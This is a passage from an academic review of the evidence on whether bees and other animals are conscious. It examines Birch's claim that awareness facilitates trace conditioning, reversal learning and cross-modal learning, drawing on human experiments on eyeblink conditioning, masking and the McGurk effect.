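Gottlieb's criticism damages the claim of sufficiency more than the facilitation hypothesis. A condition that is not sufficient for consciousness according to several serious theories cannot settle whether bees are conscious. But Birch can support the facilitation hypothesis directly with experiments in which people report what they perceived. Gottlieb puts little weight on these experiments, partly because animals cannot report and partly because he finds the human results shaky. The first reason is weak, since researchers don't need reports from bees to find out what consciousness does in people, but the second is good if he is right about the results.

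### Natural zombies

Allen-Hermanson (2008), in *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds*, bases his sceptical case on blindsight. He answers an argument Michael Tye made in 2000, before Tye's book on bees and crabs. Tye held that honeybees are conscious because they learn facts about their surroundings and use them flexibly, whereas a caterpillar responds to each stimulus in a fixed way.

Allen-Hermanson replies that blindsight patients also learn, getting better with practice at guessing what is in their blind field. If the word "river" appears there, it can influence how a patient understands the spoken word "bank", even though the patient denies seeing anything. Helen, a monkey without a working visual cortex, learned to walk around obstacles and pick up currants, and she sometimes aimed ahead of a running cockroach when she tried to grab it. If primates can do all this without visual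 experience, a bee's learning does not show that the bee has visual experience. Allen-Hermanson suspects that bees have blindsight by nature.

He proposes a test adapted from work by Petra Stoerig and Alan Cowey on monkeys with damage to the visual cortex on one side. The monkeys could accurately touch a spot where a light had flashed, even on the affected side. Stoerig and Cowey then added trials without a light and gave the monkeys a square to touch when no light had flashed. The monkeys touched the square after flashes on the affected side, so they classified lights they could locate as absent.

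In Allen-Hermanson's version, a bee first learns to land on whichever artificial flower has just lit up. It then has to fly elsewhere, to a blue pad if a flower lit up or a yellow pad if none did. He expects a natural zombie to pass the first test and fail the second. But bees might fail the second test simply because the rule is hard to learn. Stoerig and Cowey could rule this out with their monkeys because the same animals followed the rule correctly on their healthy side, a comparison that isn't possible with bees.

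Tamietto, Orsenigo and Chittka (2026), in *Bees, blindsight, and consciousness*, question the comparison between bees and blindsight. Abilities that survive in blindsight tend to be inflexible and to transfer badly to new situations or other senses, whereas bees can recognise objects across vision and touch and can learn abstract relations between stimuli. This is the best reply to Allen-Hermanson so far, but the direct comparisons are incomplete. Bees can distinguish groups of items by number when the shapes and colours change, but nobody has given primates with blindsight an equivalent test. Blindsight patients fail to distinguish shapes that differ only in their ratio of length to width, and nobody has tested bees on this. Tamietto and colleagues predict that bees will do better in both cases.

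### Spinal cords, worms and robots

Other sceptics argue that a machine could do what insects do. Birch names the biologist Shelley Adamo, the philosopher Christopher Hill and the neuroscientist Brian Key among the opponents of insect consciousness, who often argue this way. The blog post *Are insects sentient?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2023) applies the argument to locusts, which judge the distance between the rungs of a ladder and plan their steps accordingly. It says that a computer programmed to learn from experience could produce all such responses.

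Birch's own examples show why this worry is serious. A rat's disconnected spinal cord and the worm *C. elegans* both learn to avoid things, though most people would explain a dog's learned avoidance by the pain it remembered. Anyone who treats such learning as proof of feeling has to attribute feeling to the spinal cord. Denying that the cord feels anything means accepting that living nervous tissue can learn without experience, which makes the cord a real example to use in place of an imaginary robot. The sceptic can then ask why learning across a time gap should be any different, when it might need only a slightly larger circuit.

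*Designing Brains for Pain* applies this reasoning to octopuses. Experimenters used electric shocks to train octopuses not to attack a red ball, and the animals still approached white ones. Ginsburg and Jablonka took this as evidence of unlimited associative learning, because the octopuses had supposedly learned about a combination of brightness and shape. Researchers who later studied the circuit found that a simple feed-forward model, in which signals pass in only one direction, fitted their results. The behaviour is also weak evidence that the octopuses learned about a combination, since an octopus that had learned only to avoid dark things would have approached the white ball too. But a simple explanation of this experiment does not show that trace conditioning or rapid reversal can be explained as simply.

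Birch's hypothesis concerns more demanding abilities than learned avoidance, so the spinal cord and the worm are not counterexamples to it. The robot argument alone isn't one either. It shows that something could learn in these ways without experience, but not that bees do, just as aeroplanes don't show that sparrows fly without flapping their wings. If the possibility of an unconscious robot counted decisively against experience in bees, a good enough robot would count against it in humans, whom the blog post describes, along with other animals, as computers programmed to learn from experience. The sceptic needs to show that a bee's learning works the way the robot's does.

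Birch and colleagues treat artificial learners separately, comparing them to computer viruses, which have unlimited heredity but exist only because living people wrote them. Similarly, an unconscious machine might acquire unlimited associative learning from its conscious designers, but this would not show that such learning could evolve first in a world without experience. The comparison protects their historical claim from the counterexample of such a machine. But if engineers can produce this learning without the hallmarks of consciousness, we still need a reason to think natural selection could not.

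### Is there a fact to discover?

In *Human and Animal Minds: The Consciousness Questions Laid to Rest* (2019), Peter Carruthers denies that there is any fact of the matter about which animals are conscious. Birch credits him with noticing that global workspace theory leaves open how widely a broadcast has to reach for its content to be conscious. We can imagine a series of animals, from one whose broadcast reaches every "consumer" system that humans have to one whose broadcast reaches only memory and the control of movement. We might know everything about how each brain works and still not know where in the series consciousness stops. If there is no further fact to know, the question of whether a bee is conscious may have no definite answer, just as no exact number of houses turns a village into a town.

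This reasoning holds only if consciousness consists in information being broadcast to enough systems. If consciousness depends on something else, such as signals returning to earlier visual areas, then losing one consumer system after another need not make the question indeterminate. The series also leaves clear cases at both ends. Birch and colleagues note that a bacterium is alive and a sugar molecule isn't, even though people can dispute the cases in between. Carruthers could reply that bees are among the disputed cases.

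If experiments show that the abilities in Birch's cluster evolve together and fail together under masking, there may be a real boundary between animals that have the cluster and animals that do not. Birch suggests that researchers might then find a core broadcasting mechanism in all the animals with the cluster, which would give the workspace theory the detail it now lacks. If the abilities instead turn up in every combination, with no common mechanism, Carruthers's view becomes more plausible.

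### Access without experience

Another objection grants that a bee is either conscious or not, but denies that we can tell which from how it learns. It relies on a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block drew in 1995. A state is *access conscious* if its content is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. This is separate from whether there is anything it is like to be in that state. Block illustrated the distinction with an imaginary "superblindsight" patient, who knows what is in his blind field without being prompted to guess, but has no visual experience of it. Allen-Hermanson warns against treating this as a real possibility, but it shows how access could in principle occur without experience.

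Human experiments measure access more directly than experience. Researchers count a tone as consciously perceived if the volunteer can report it, and people can report only information they have access to. If people learn better with the tones they report, something about those trials helps learning. Access is the obvious candidate, and experience might accompany it without contributing to learning.

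Some scientific theories make this a practical concern. On the recurrent processing theory, associated with Victor Lamme, visual experience arises when signals return to earlier parts of the visual system, whether or not attention then makes the information available elsewhere in the brain (access). If hearing works similarly, a volunteer absorbed in a film might experience every tone but fail to learn what the tones predict because she lacked access to them. Distraction would then show only that learning depends on access. Backward masking would not separate experience from access either if the mask interrupts the returning signals, because it would remove both.

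Birch replies that experience could come before access and still help with learning, by supplying richer information to the systems that use it. Gottlieb answers that on the classic version of Lamme's theory, access and experience can each occur without the other, so neither explains the other. Birch also argues that a critic who rejects all cognitive evidence about experience is objecting to consciousness science in general, and that animal researchers have no special duty to convince her. That is a fair response to such a critic, but it does not answer Lamme's supporters, who study consciousness experimentally and disagree about what the experiments measure.

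### What the disagreement turns on

Much depends on how learning is linked to consciousness in humans. If people learn just as well from stimuli they do not consciously perceive, Ginsburg and Jablonka are wrong and Birch loses his examples. If awareness helps but is not necessary, Birch is right and Ginsburg and Jablonka are still wrong, because their view requires the learning to fail completely without awareness. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of their 2019 book, takes their general approach seriously but points out that people can learn a surprising amount unconsciously, including to fear things they have seen only subliminally. No such result would satisfy someone who thinks the experiments measure only access.

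The next question is whether animals have the abilities in the right form. Birch would not accept as enough partial trace conditioning, relearning a reversed rule only after thousands of trials, or matching a smell pattern to a visual one through an innate rather than learned connection.

If masking made the abilities fail together, a sceptic would find that harder to dismiss. Ginsburg and Jablonka share Birch's prediction about masking, and Birch and colleagues make a similar prediction about brain damage. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats, so on their view it should impair other components as well. If each ability can fail separately, the case for a common cause is much weaker.

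Researchers also need an independent sign that a mask has worked on bees. Tamietto and colleagues suggest adapting tests in which monkeys and rodents show how confident they are, for example by betting a larger or smaller reward on their choice. A bee that chose correctly after a masked stimulus but bet as little as it does when guessing would resemble a blindsight patient. This evidence would still be indirect, because a confidence signal might be unconscious too.

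The two sides also disagree about what a simple mechanism would show. If one small circuit produced all three abilities and explained why they fail together, the sceptic could explain the behaviour completely without referring to experience. But neurons presumably explain human learning completely too, and we don't conclude that people feel nothing. To use the circuit as evidence against consciousness in bees, the sceptic would need a reason to think it lacks whatever makes the human process conscious, while Birch would need a reason to think that feature is present.

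## Does learning across a time gap require awareness in humans?

Birch's claim that conscious perception helps people learn across a gap relies mainly on work by Robert Clark and Larry Squire, beginning with two experiments from 1998 and 1999. Their volunteers could learn that a sound predicted a puff of air to the eye without noticing the connection, as long as the sound was still playing when the air arrived. When a silent gap separated the two, only people who noticed the connection learned it. Later researchers have mostly agreed that awareness matters when there is a gap, but several have found that it matters just as much when there isn't one. It is also unclear how much either result bears on Birch's hypothesis, because the experimenters tested whether people knew what the sound predicted and did not compare people who consciously heard it with people who didn't.

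### Clark and Squire's experiments

Clark and Squire (1998), in *Classical Conditioning and Brain Systems*, used eyeblink conditioning. The US is a puff of air, which makes people blink, and the CS is a sound. With training, people begin to blink at the sound, before the air arrives. Clark and Squire used two delay schedules and two trace schedules. Knuttinen, Power and colleagues (2001), in *Awareness in Classical Differential Eyeblink Conditioning in Young and Aging Humans*, followed the procedure closely and give these timings in milliseconds:

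| Schedule | Length of sound | Silent gap | Start of sound to start of puff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay 750 | 850 | none | 750 |
| Trace 500 | 250 | 500 | 750 |
| Delay 1250 | 1,350 | none | 1,250 |
| Trace 1000 | 250 | 1,000 | 1,250 |

Each trace schedule has a matching delay schedule in which people wait just as long for the puff, so any difference between the two should come from the gap.

Every volunteer heard two sounds, a tone and a burst of white noise. One always came with the puff and the other never did. The learning score is the percentage of trials on which someone blinked at the sound paired with the puff, minus the percentage for the other sound. Someone who blinks at 60% of the paired sounds and 20% of the others scores 40. Someone who has become jumpy and blinks at every sound scores zero.

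The experimenters told the volunteers that the study was about the effects of distraction and showed them a silent film during the 120 training trials. Afterwards the volunteers answered true-or-false questions, including 17 about how the sounds and the puff were related, such as "I believe the tone predicted when the airpuff would come". Knuttinen and colleagues counted people as aware if they got about 13 or more of these 17 right, which someone guessing would do roughly one time in forty.

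Clark and Squire tested 48 volunteers and four patients with severe amnesia from damage that included the hippocampus. Among the volunteers, awareness of the connection between the stimuli was unrelated to success in delay conditioning, but only aware people succeeded in trace conditioning. The patients learned the delay task at a normal rate, failed the trace task and showed no awareness of the connection on the questionnaire. Clark and Squire concluded that trace conditioning depends on declarative memory, which people can consciously recall and report. On their account, the cerebellum and brainstem are enough for delay conditioning, while trace conditioning also requires the hippocampus and cortex. They suggested that trace conditioning might offer a way to study awareness in animals.

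The comparison groups were small. Clark's lecture slides, *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems*, compare seven aware volunteers with seven unaware ones on one task and with only three on the other. Groups this small can reveal a large difference, such as the one Clark and Squire found in trace conditioning, but they are much less useful for showing that awareness makes no difference to delay conditioning.

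The patients were awake and could presumably hear the sounds, so their failure at trace conditioning suggests that consciously hearing a sound is not enough for it, and that memory damage can prevent it. Their questionnaire answers are weak evidence that they never noticed the connection, since someone with severe amnesia might notice it and then forget it before the questions begin.

In *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning* (1999), Clark and Squire tried to control awareness as well as measure it. They gave one group a demanding second task during trace conditioning and another group a second task during delay conditioning. Before trace conditioning, they explained the connection between the stimuli to two more groups, one of which also had the second task. Preventing awareness disrupted trace conditioning but not delay conditioning, and explaining the connection helped people learn across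 the gap. But the second task disrupted trace conditioning even in people who had heard the explanation.

This last result suggests that being told the rule in advance is not enough. People may need to keep the rule in mind from trial to trial, or the second task may take away attention that trace conditioning needs for some other reason. Droege, Schwob and Weiss (2021), in *Fishnition*, argue that Clark and Squire's unaware volunteers failed because their attention was on the film, and would almost certainly have learned the association without it. On their view, success at trace conditioning is not a good test of consciousness, and it would be more informative to find that an animal normally learns across a gap but fails when it has something else to attend to.

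Conscious knowledge may be a by-product of learning that depends on the hippocampus, rather than a cause of it. Knuttinen and colleagues credit this suggestion to LaBar and Disterhoft, whose 1998 paper, *Conditioning, awareness, and the hippocampus*, criticised Clark and Squire's theory and methods. To see whether awareness or learning came first, Clark, Squire and Joseph Manns had people press a button when they expected the puff. The button presses and the learned blinks increased at about the same time. We would expect this if awareness helped people learn, but also if one process in the brain produced both. The 1999 group that benefited from an explanation is better evidence that awareness contributes to learning.

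### The dispute over delay conditioning

Clark and Squire's volunteers had a mean age of about 67, and older people are generally worse at eyeblink conditioning. Knuttinen and colleagues therefore tested 69 people aged 20 to 35 and 65 people aged 60 to 75, each on one of the four schedules. Here are the approximate learning scores at the end of training:

| Schedule | Aware people | Unaware people |
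|---|---|---|
| Delay 750 and delay 1250 | 50 or more | 10 |
| Trace 500 | 40 | 10 or less |
| Trace 1000 | 40 if young, 25 if older | 0 |

The study confirmed Clark and Squire's result for trace conditioning in both age groups but contradicted it for delay conditioning. Everyone who learned to discriminate between the sounds in the delay tasks was aware of the connection. The questions about the film gave no sign that unaware people had paid more attention to it, because both groups got at least nine out of ten right. Birch cites this study and a 2004 one by Christian Bellebaum and Irene Daum as replications of the trace conditioning result.

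Manns, Clark and Squire suggested that the laboratories disagreed because they counted blinks differently. An aware person may blink deliberately to avoid the puff, and deliberate blinks are poor evidence about automatic learning. Clark and Squire therefore ignored blinks that began more than half a second before the puff. Knuttinen and colleagues ignored only blinks in the first tenth of a second after the sound began, so they may have counted some deliberate blinks as conditioned ones.

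This explanation has not held up well. In *Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* (2011), Peter Lovibond and colleagues reported two experiments using Clark and Squire's procedure. They found learning only in aware people on both kinds of schedule. In later experiments, Lovibond and Gabrielle Weidemann counted only blinks in the last half-second before the puff and still found a link between awareness and delay conditioning.

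Another possibility is that awareness helps people tell two sounds apart, whether or not there is a gap. *Awareness and differential eyeblink conditioning* (2020) supports this. It varied how similar the two tones were, and people could learn the delay task without awareness when the tones were easy to distinguish. Knuttinen and colleagues also describe an experiment by Maria Carrillo and others in which a distracting task impaired delay conditioning with two tones, but did not significantly affect delay or trace conditioning with one. This result is some evidence against the view that the gap is what makes awareness necessary.

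Manns, Clark and Squire argued that a single sound gives a purer test of unconscious learning. In their experiment, which Clark plots in his slides, 20 people learned a delay task and 20 a trace task. The researchers measured awareness early in training and compared it with how often people later blinked at the sound. The correlation was 0.49 for trace conditioning and −0.13 for delay conditioning. The difference between these correlations falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (z ≈ 1.94, p ≈ 0.052).

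Lovibond, Weidemann and colleagues tested a much larger sample of 166 students in *The role of contingency awareness in single-cue human eyeblink conditioning* (2013). People usually notice at once that a single tone predicts a puff, so the experimenters disguised the connection. They told the students that the experiment was about hearing, and had them match the volume of each tone to one of several spoken letters. They also included trials with a puff and no tone, and trials with neither. Aware students showed stronger learning, and this advantage did not differ detectably between delay and trace conditioning.

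### Does all human conditioning need awareness?

Lovibond and David Shanks hold that nobody has convincingly shown conditioning in people unaware of the connection between the CS and the US. According to *In the Blink of an Eye* (2012), they object that studies cited as evidence of unconscious delay conditioning used inadequate measures of awareness or procedures that made people seem less aware than they were. Lovibond proposes that a single coordinated system, rather than Clark and Squire's two memory systems, produces both conscious knowledge and learned responses.

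Small errors in measuring awareness can make it look as if people learned unconsciously. Suppose an experimenter classifies 50 people as unaware, but ten of them have noticed the connection, and their blink rate is 30 percentage points higher on trials with the tone than on trials without it. Even if the other 40 have learned nothing, the group will show an average effect of six points, which the experimenter may report as unconscious learning.

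Lovibond's experiment may contain an example of unconscious learning. The students classified as unaware showed some sign of learning, but it just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Under a stricter definition of unawareness, the effect shrank and was no longer close to significant. This suggests that some of the "unaware" students knew about the connection, though it does not rule out a little unconscious learning in the rest.

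Weidemann, Satkunarajah and Lovibond (2016), in *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, designed a delay experiment to test whether awareness makes a difference when everyone is paying attention. Students saw a series of coloured shapes, each followed by a tone or a puff of air while the shape was still on the screen. They had to press one button if the shape was the same as the last one and another if they heard a tone. One particular shape always came with the puff, but because the students had first practised the two tasks separately, they had little reason to connect them. The experimenters gave three groups of 20 the same tasks and different information:

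| What the experimenters told them | Aware afterwards | Learning to blink at the right shape |
|---|---|---|
| which shape came before the puff | 20 of 20 | clear from the first block of trials |
| that the tasks were related, but not how | 16 of 20 | increased gradually |
| nothing about a connection | 9 of 20 | no better than a control group with no connection to learn |

The 15 unaware students in the last two groups combined showed no reliable sign of learning, although they attended to the shapes well enough to do both tasks almost perfectly. Since only the instructions differed, this is strong evidence that awareness helps with this kind of delay conditioning. Distraction would be a less plausible explanation here than for Clark and Squire's results, but unaware people might still learn with more training or with stimuli that were easier to tell apart.

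An experiment that Clark, Manns and Squire published in 2001 is the most interesting evidence on the other side. The puff followed the sound on some trials but not others, in an unpredictable order, and people rated how strongly they expected the next puff. After several puffs in a row, they expected another less strongly, which is the gambler's fallacy. An automatic association should instead grow stronger with each pairing. In trace conditioning, people blinked more when they expected the puff more strongly, but in delay conditioning they blinked more after a run of puffs, even though they expected another less.

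Weidemann and colleagues say researchers disagree about whether such changes in blinking are due to learning. For example, a run of recent puffs might make people more likely to blink at anything. But this alone would not explain why trace conditioning showed the opposite pattern. Clark and Squire may therefore be right that delay conditioning has an automatic component, even if they were wrong that awareness plays no part in it.

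Birch's reply to the dispute is that awareness can still help with trace conditioning even if it also helps with delay conditioning. This is true, but if Lovibond is right, a mask that removes awareness in people should impair both kinds of conditioning. A bee that still managed delay conditioning under a mask, as Birch predicts, would then not match the human pattern.

The inference from people to animals would also be weaker. If even the simplest conditioning depends on awareness in humans, the rat's disconnected spinal cord presumably learns in some other way, and a sceptic could say that a bee that learns across a time gap does too.

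### Hearing a sound and knowing what it predicts

A commuter might hear a chime at a railway station every morning without noticing that it always comes before an announcement of a delay. She has *stimulus awareness* because she is aware of the chime, but she lacks *contingency awareness*, which is knowing that one event predicts another. Birch's hypothesis is about stimulus awareness.

Clark and Squire's questionnaire measured contingency awareness, meaning whether people knew what predicted the puff of air. Their tones were 85 decibels, which people can easily hear, and Knuttinen and colleagues told volunteers to expect tones, static and puffs of air. Some people might have been so absorbed in the film that they did not consciously hear the sounds, but questions about what predicted the puff would not identify them. Birch writes that presenting a tone subliminally appears to prevent trace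 conditioning in humans but not delay conditioning. Clark and Squire's experiments do not show this, because the tones were audible and people were distracted from them.

The students in Weidemann's experiment had to look at every shape and compare it with the last one, so they almost certainly saw the shapes consciously. But those who did not know which shape predicted the puff failed to learn. This does not refute Birch, because an experiment in which both groups consciously perceive the stimulus cannot be used to test whether conscious perception helps.

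Birch could answer that stimulus awareness might help with trace conditioning by making contingency awareness possible, since people can't normally work out what a sound predicts if they have never consciously heard it. This is plausible, but it makes the test harder to apply to bees. A bee might consciously smell an odour without explicitly knowing what it predicts. If the bee learns across a time gap without that knowledge, it is not learning in the way these experiments link to awareness in humans.

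Experiments with very quiet sounds come closer to what Birch needs. Knight, Nguyen and Bandettini, in *Expression of conditional fear with and without awareness* (2003), trained people on a delay task in which one tone predicted a loud burst of noise and another did not. They played the tones just above and just below the volume at which people could hear them. On each trial they measured how strongly people expected the noise and how much people sweated, which is a sign of fear. People expected the noise only after tones they heard, but they sweated more after the predictive tone than after the other even when they said they had heard nothing. In 2006 the same researchers added a trace task, in which people responded appropriately only to tones they heard.

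This is the contrast Birch describes, and it involves the right kind of awareness. However, the tones people missed were also quieter, and a weak signal might be enough for the easier task but too faint for the harder one. The same people heard the tones on other trials, when they could have learned what each one meant. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether people need to hear a tone to use what they have learned than about whether they need to hear it to learn.

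### Patients, sleepers and masked stimuli

If people can learn across a gap while completely unconscious, they need neither kind of awareness to do it. Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues (2009) tried trace eyeblink conditioning with patients diagnosed as vegetative or minimally conscious. Vegetative patients open their eyes at times but show no behavioural sign of awareness, while minimally conscious patients show slight or inconsistent signs. Some of the patients learned to respond to the sound that predicted the air puff, and their response grew as the puff approached. Droege and colleagues cite conditioning in vegetative patients as a reason to doubt that trace conditioning depends on consciousness.

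Bekinschtein and colleagues instead concluded that some of these patients might be partly conscious. Doctors make the diagnosis from behaviour, so they can miss a patient who has experiences but cannot move or speak. We can't use the conditioning itself to settle whether the patients were conscious, because the dispute is about whether trace conditioning shows consciousness. Two other findings give some support to Bekinschtein and colleagues' interpretation. Healthy volunteers under general anaesthesia did not learn, and patients who learned more were more likely to recover later. Neither finding is decisive, because anaesthesia disrupts much besides consciousness, and a less damaged brain may be better at both learning and recovering. The patients are therefore neither a clear case of learning without consciousness nor good evidence for Birch's view.

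Anat Arzi and colleagues (2012) tested learning during sleep by measuring sniffing, which changes in response to odours without the person waking up. They played tones to sleepers and followed them with pleasant or unpleasant odours. People sniff more deeply at pleasant odours, and the sleepers began to sniff more deeply at the tones that had preceded pleasant odours, even when no odour followed. The effect persisted after they woke up, though they did not remember learning anything.

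The sleepers probably had no contingency awareness in the sense that Clark and Squire measured, since they could not report the connection afterwards. It is less certain that they were unaware of the tones, since a sound can become part of a dream that the sleeper later forgets. A deeper sniff shows that a sleeper associates a tone with a pleasant odour, but it is unclear whether the sleepers also learned how long the gap was, so this could be what Birch calls partial trace conditioning. Since his claim concerns the full form, the experiment is a stronger objection to the general idea that learning across a gap requires awareness than to his version.

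Masking provides the most direct test, because the subject is awake and the experimenter can ask about the stimulus itself. Droege and colleagues also mention evidence of trace conditioning with a masked CS. Such an experiment counts against a need for stimulus awareness only if it shows that people did not see the stimulus even dimly. Asking them once at the end is not enough, since they may have glimpsed it on a few trials and forgotten, so it is better to ask on every trial. Lovibond and Shanks's complaint about insensitive measures applies here too, although it concerns awareness of the connection rather than of the stimulus.

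### Why Birch says "facilitates"

Suppose experimenters match the strength of the signal in two conditions, rule out dim conscious perception of the masked CS, and find that 30% of people learn across a gap when a mask hides the CS and 70% when they see it clearly. Trace conditioning would not require stimulus awareness, because many people learned without it, but awareness would still facilitate it, because more than twice as many people learned when they had it. To refute the claim that awareness facilitates this ability, the experimenters would have to find that people learned equally well in both conditions.

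Arzi's sleepers show that people can learn something across a gap while asleep, but we do not know whether they would have learned faster or more reliably awake. Nor can we compare the patients with themselves in a fully conscious state. To the extent that we believe these people were unconscious, their learning is evidence that consciousness is not strictly required, but it leaves open whether consciousness helps.

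Birch describes Clark and Squire's results as showing that people can learn the association only when they are aware of the stimuli and the interval between them, which is a stronger claim than his hypothesis needs. He could drop the "only" and keep the hypothesis, but trace conditioning would then be less useful as a marker of consciousness. If the figures of 70% and 30% carried over to animals, learning across a gap would be about 2.3 times as probable in a conscious animal as in an unconscious one. Someone who began with a probability of 0.1 that bees are conscious would then raise it to about 0.21 on finding that bees can learn this way. If such learning required consciousness in every species, the probability would rise to 1, but the human experiments give us no reason to believe that it does.

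## Do reversal and cross-modal learning require awareness in humans?

The eyeblink experiments mostly tested whether people knew what a sound predicted. For rapid reversal learning and cross-modal learning, Birch relies on experiments that hide the stimulus, which test his hypothesis more directly. But there are far fewer of them. His claim about reversal learning rests on one paper. For cross-modal learning, he cites one paper in favour and one against, and calls the evidence inconclusive.

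### Arrows that stop being reliable

In *Learning Rapidly about the Relevance of Visual Cues Requires Conscious Awareness*, Travers, Frith and Shea (2017) tested whether people can quickly learn how much to trust a cue they do not consciously see.

In the first experiment, a volunteer looked at the centre of a screen. A double arrowhead pointing left or right appeared just above or below that point, and then a mask made of both arrowheads superimposed covered it for 33 milliseconds. An X then appeared on the left or the right, and the volunteer pressed the button on that side as fast as possible. The arrowhead stayed on the screen for 400 milliseconds in half of the experiment, which made it easy to see, and for only 33 milliseconds in the other half.

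Each half had two blocks of 100 trials. The arrowhead pointed towards the X on 75% of trials in one block and away from it on 75% in the other. Some people began with the first kind of block and others with the second, and nobody told them when the rule changed.

The researchers measured how much more slowly people responded when the arrowhead pointed the wrong way. Someone who takes 350 milliseconds to respond after a correct arrowhead and 380 after a misleading one has a cueing effect of 30 milliseconds. This effect should shrink when arrowheads usually point the wrong way, and it should become negative if people learn to expect the X on the opposite side.

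The second experiment tested a subtler kind of learning. The arrowhead was right 50%, 69% or 88% of the time, and its reliability changed every 33 to 38 trials. Volunteers looked towards the target instead of pressing a button, in case unconscious learning affected the eyes but not the hands. The Bayes factors in this table state how many times more probable the results are on one hypothesis than on the other:

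| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 26, each with both kinds of cue | 14 with visible cues, 14 with masked cues |
| Duration of masked cue | 33 ms | 49 ms |
| Bayes factor for learning, visible cues | 52.4 | 8.9 |
| Bayes factor against learning, masked cues | 3.3 | 21.6 |
| Correct answers about the masked cue's direction | 50% | 65% |

When the arrowheads were visible, people relied on them more in the blocks where they were more reliable. In the second experiment, people adjusted after a single trial, relying more on an arrowhead if the previous one had been right. Masked arrowheads still affected people, who were about 9 milliseconds slower in the first experiment when one pointed the wrong way. But this effect did not detectably change with the arrowheads' reliability.

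### What the failure to learn can show

Travers and colleagues tested directly whether the results with visible and masked cues differed, and found that they did in both experiments (p = 0.002 and p = 0.009). This test was needed because a significant result with visible cues and a non-significant one with masked cues would not be enough to show a difference. It is less certain that people learned nothing from the masked cues. Given a Bayes factor of 3.3, someone who started at even odds would put the probability of no learning at about 0.77. The Bayes factor of 21.6 looks much stronger, but only 14 people saw those cues, and the statistical model allowed them to differ in overall speed but not in how strongly the arrowheads affected them. Models of this kind can overstate the evidence from many trials with few people.

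The effect was also smaller, so learning had less to change. If people had learned enough to reduce a 9-millisecond effect by a third, the experimenters would have had to detect a change of 3 milliseconds.

The larger problem is that the visible cue lasted about 12 times as long as the masked one. The target X appeared 433 milliseconds after the start of a visible arrowhead, but only 66 milliseconds after the start of a masked one, including the time the mask was shown. To use an arrowhead that usually points the wrong way, people have to override a habit, which may take longer than 66 milliseconds even if they have learned the new rule. The extra time seems to have mattered in the second experiment, where people moved their eyes before the target appeared on 20% of trials with visible cues and 5% with masked ones. So the comparison did not hold all else fixed, as a test of Birch's hypothesis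 should. A blank pause after the mask would have equalised the time before the target, but the visible arrowhead would still have been shown for longer.

It is also doubtful that people learned a reversed rule. When visible arrowheads usually pointed away from the X, the average cueing effect was indistinguishable from zero; it would have been negative if people had come to expect the X on the opposite side. They seem to have stopped trusting the arrowheads without learning to use them in reverse. They had also known what arrows mean since childhood, whereas a bee in a reversal experiment learns both the original rule and its opposite from the experimenter. The experiments therefore link awareness to quickly adjusting how much people trust a familiar cue. This resembles rapid reversal learning, but Birch's argument needs evidence about relearning an arbitrary rule.

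Travers and colleagues claim only that consciousness made learning easier. They allow that unconscious learning may need more than 100 trials, or a more sensitive measure to detect it. Some earlier researchers, including Glen Bodner and colleagues, had found that masked cues influenced people less when most were misleading. But most of those studies compared different groups, so they did not track anyone adjusting to a change. When Bodner and Stalinski changed the cues' reliability within the same people, only those doing a second mental task adapted, which is hard to explain on any view.

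### Lips that people cannot see

For cross-modal learning, Birch begins with the McGurk effect. When people watch a video of lips forming "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", many hear "da". Their brains combine the sight and the sound without their noticing.

In *The function of consciousness in multisensory integration*, Palmer and Ramsey (2012) hid a speaker's lips using flash suppression. In this method, rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye keep people from consciously seeing an image shown to the other, often for several seconds. The McGurk effect occurred only when people consciously saw the lips. Palmer and Ramsey concluded that information can cross from one sense to another only if people are conscious of it in the first sense.

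This is weak support for Birch's claim, because the McGurk effect does not involve learning during the experiment. It relies on a lifetime's experience of which lip movements go with which sounds. If the effect vanishes when people are not aware of seeing the lips, that shows that the lips do not change what they hear, but not that they would struggle to associate a new sound with a new sight.

Three other experiments in the same paper did involve learning, and their results suggest the opposite. People heard speech while flash suppression hid two pairs of moving lips, one of which matched the speech. A visible target then appeared where either the matching lips or the other lips had been. People recognized the target better in one place than the other, and which place was better depended on how often targets appeared in each. So people had matched the speech to lips they never saw, and had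 learned where that match predicted a target. Palmer and Ramsey can accept this because the influence came from the speech, which was conscious. But the result fits poorly with the masked arrowheads, from which people learned nothing detectable. The difference may be because suppressed lips can be shown for far longer than 33 milliseconds.

Other experiments confirm that a sound people consciously hear can interact with an unseen image. In *Detection of Audiovisual Speech Correspondences Without Visual Awareness*, people heard a sentence while flash suppression hid a talking face, and the researchers timed how long the face took to become visible. In many such studies, a signal people consciously perceived through one sense helped a matching signal from another sense reach awareness.

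Attention also influences the McGurk effect. *The Psychologist* reports an experiment in which the effect occurred about a quarter less often when students had a second task to do, although they could still see the lips clearly. Attention may not explain all of Palmer and Ramsey's result, because suppression abolished the effect and distraction only reduced it. But suppression weakens the visual signal as well as removing awareness of it, and the McGurk effect might need a strong signal.

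### Learning from names that people do not hear

The evidence on the other side comes from experiments in which both stimuli were below the threshold of awareness. In 2014, Nathan Faivre and colleagues reported that people could unconsciously match a spoken number to a written one, but this only required them to use a connection they already knew. In *Prevailing theories of consciousness are challenged by novel cross-modal associations*, Scott, Samaha and colleagues tested whether people could unconsciously form a new one.

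In their main cross-modal experiment, they first found, for each of 60 volunteers, a volume and a display time at which the volunteer reported not recognising words. They then played a male name too quietly to recognise and followed it with a creative profession, such as "pianist", in pale grey letters between two masks. They paired another name with an uncreative profession, such as "accountant". They presented each pair twice while the volunteer responded to visible arrows. Finally, the volunteer heard one of the names clearly, saw one of the professions clearly, and classified the profession as creative or uncreative as fast as possible.

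People were slower when the name was the one that had accompanied that profession (p = 0.013, Bayes factor 6.3), although an association might be expected to make them faster. Scott and colleagues explain that a cue can slow people down if it arrives several hundred milliseconds early, because people suppress the response it suggests and then have to overcome the suppression. They did not predict this direction before their first experiment, which used only sounds. But the effect went the same way in all four of their experiments with subliminal stimuli, so they were probably not just interpreting noise.

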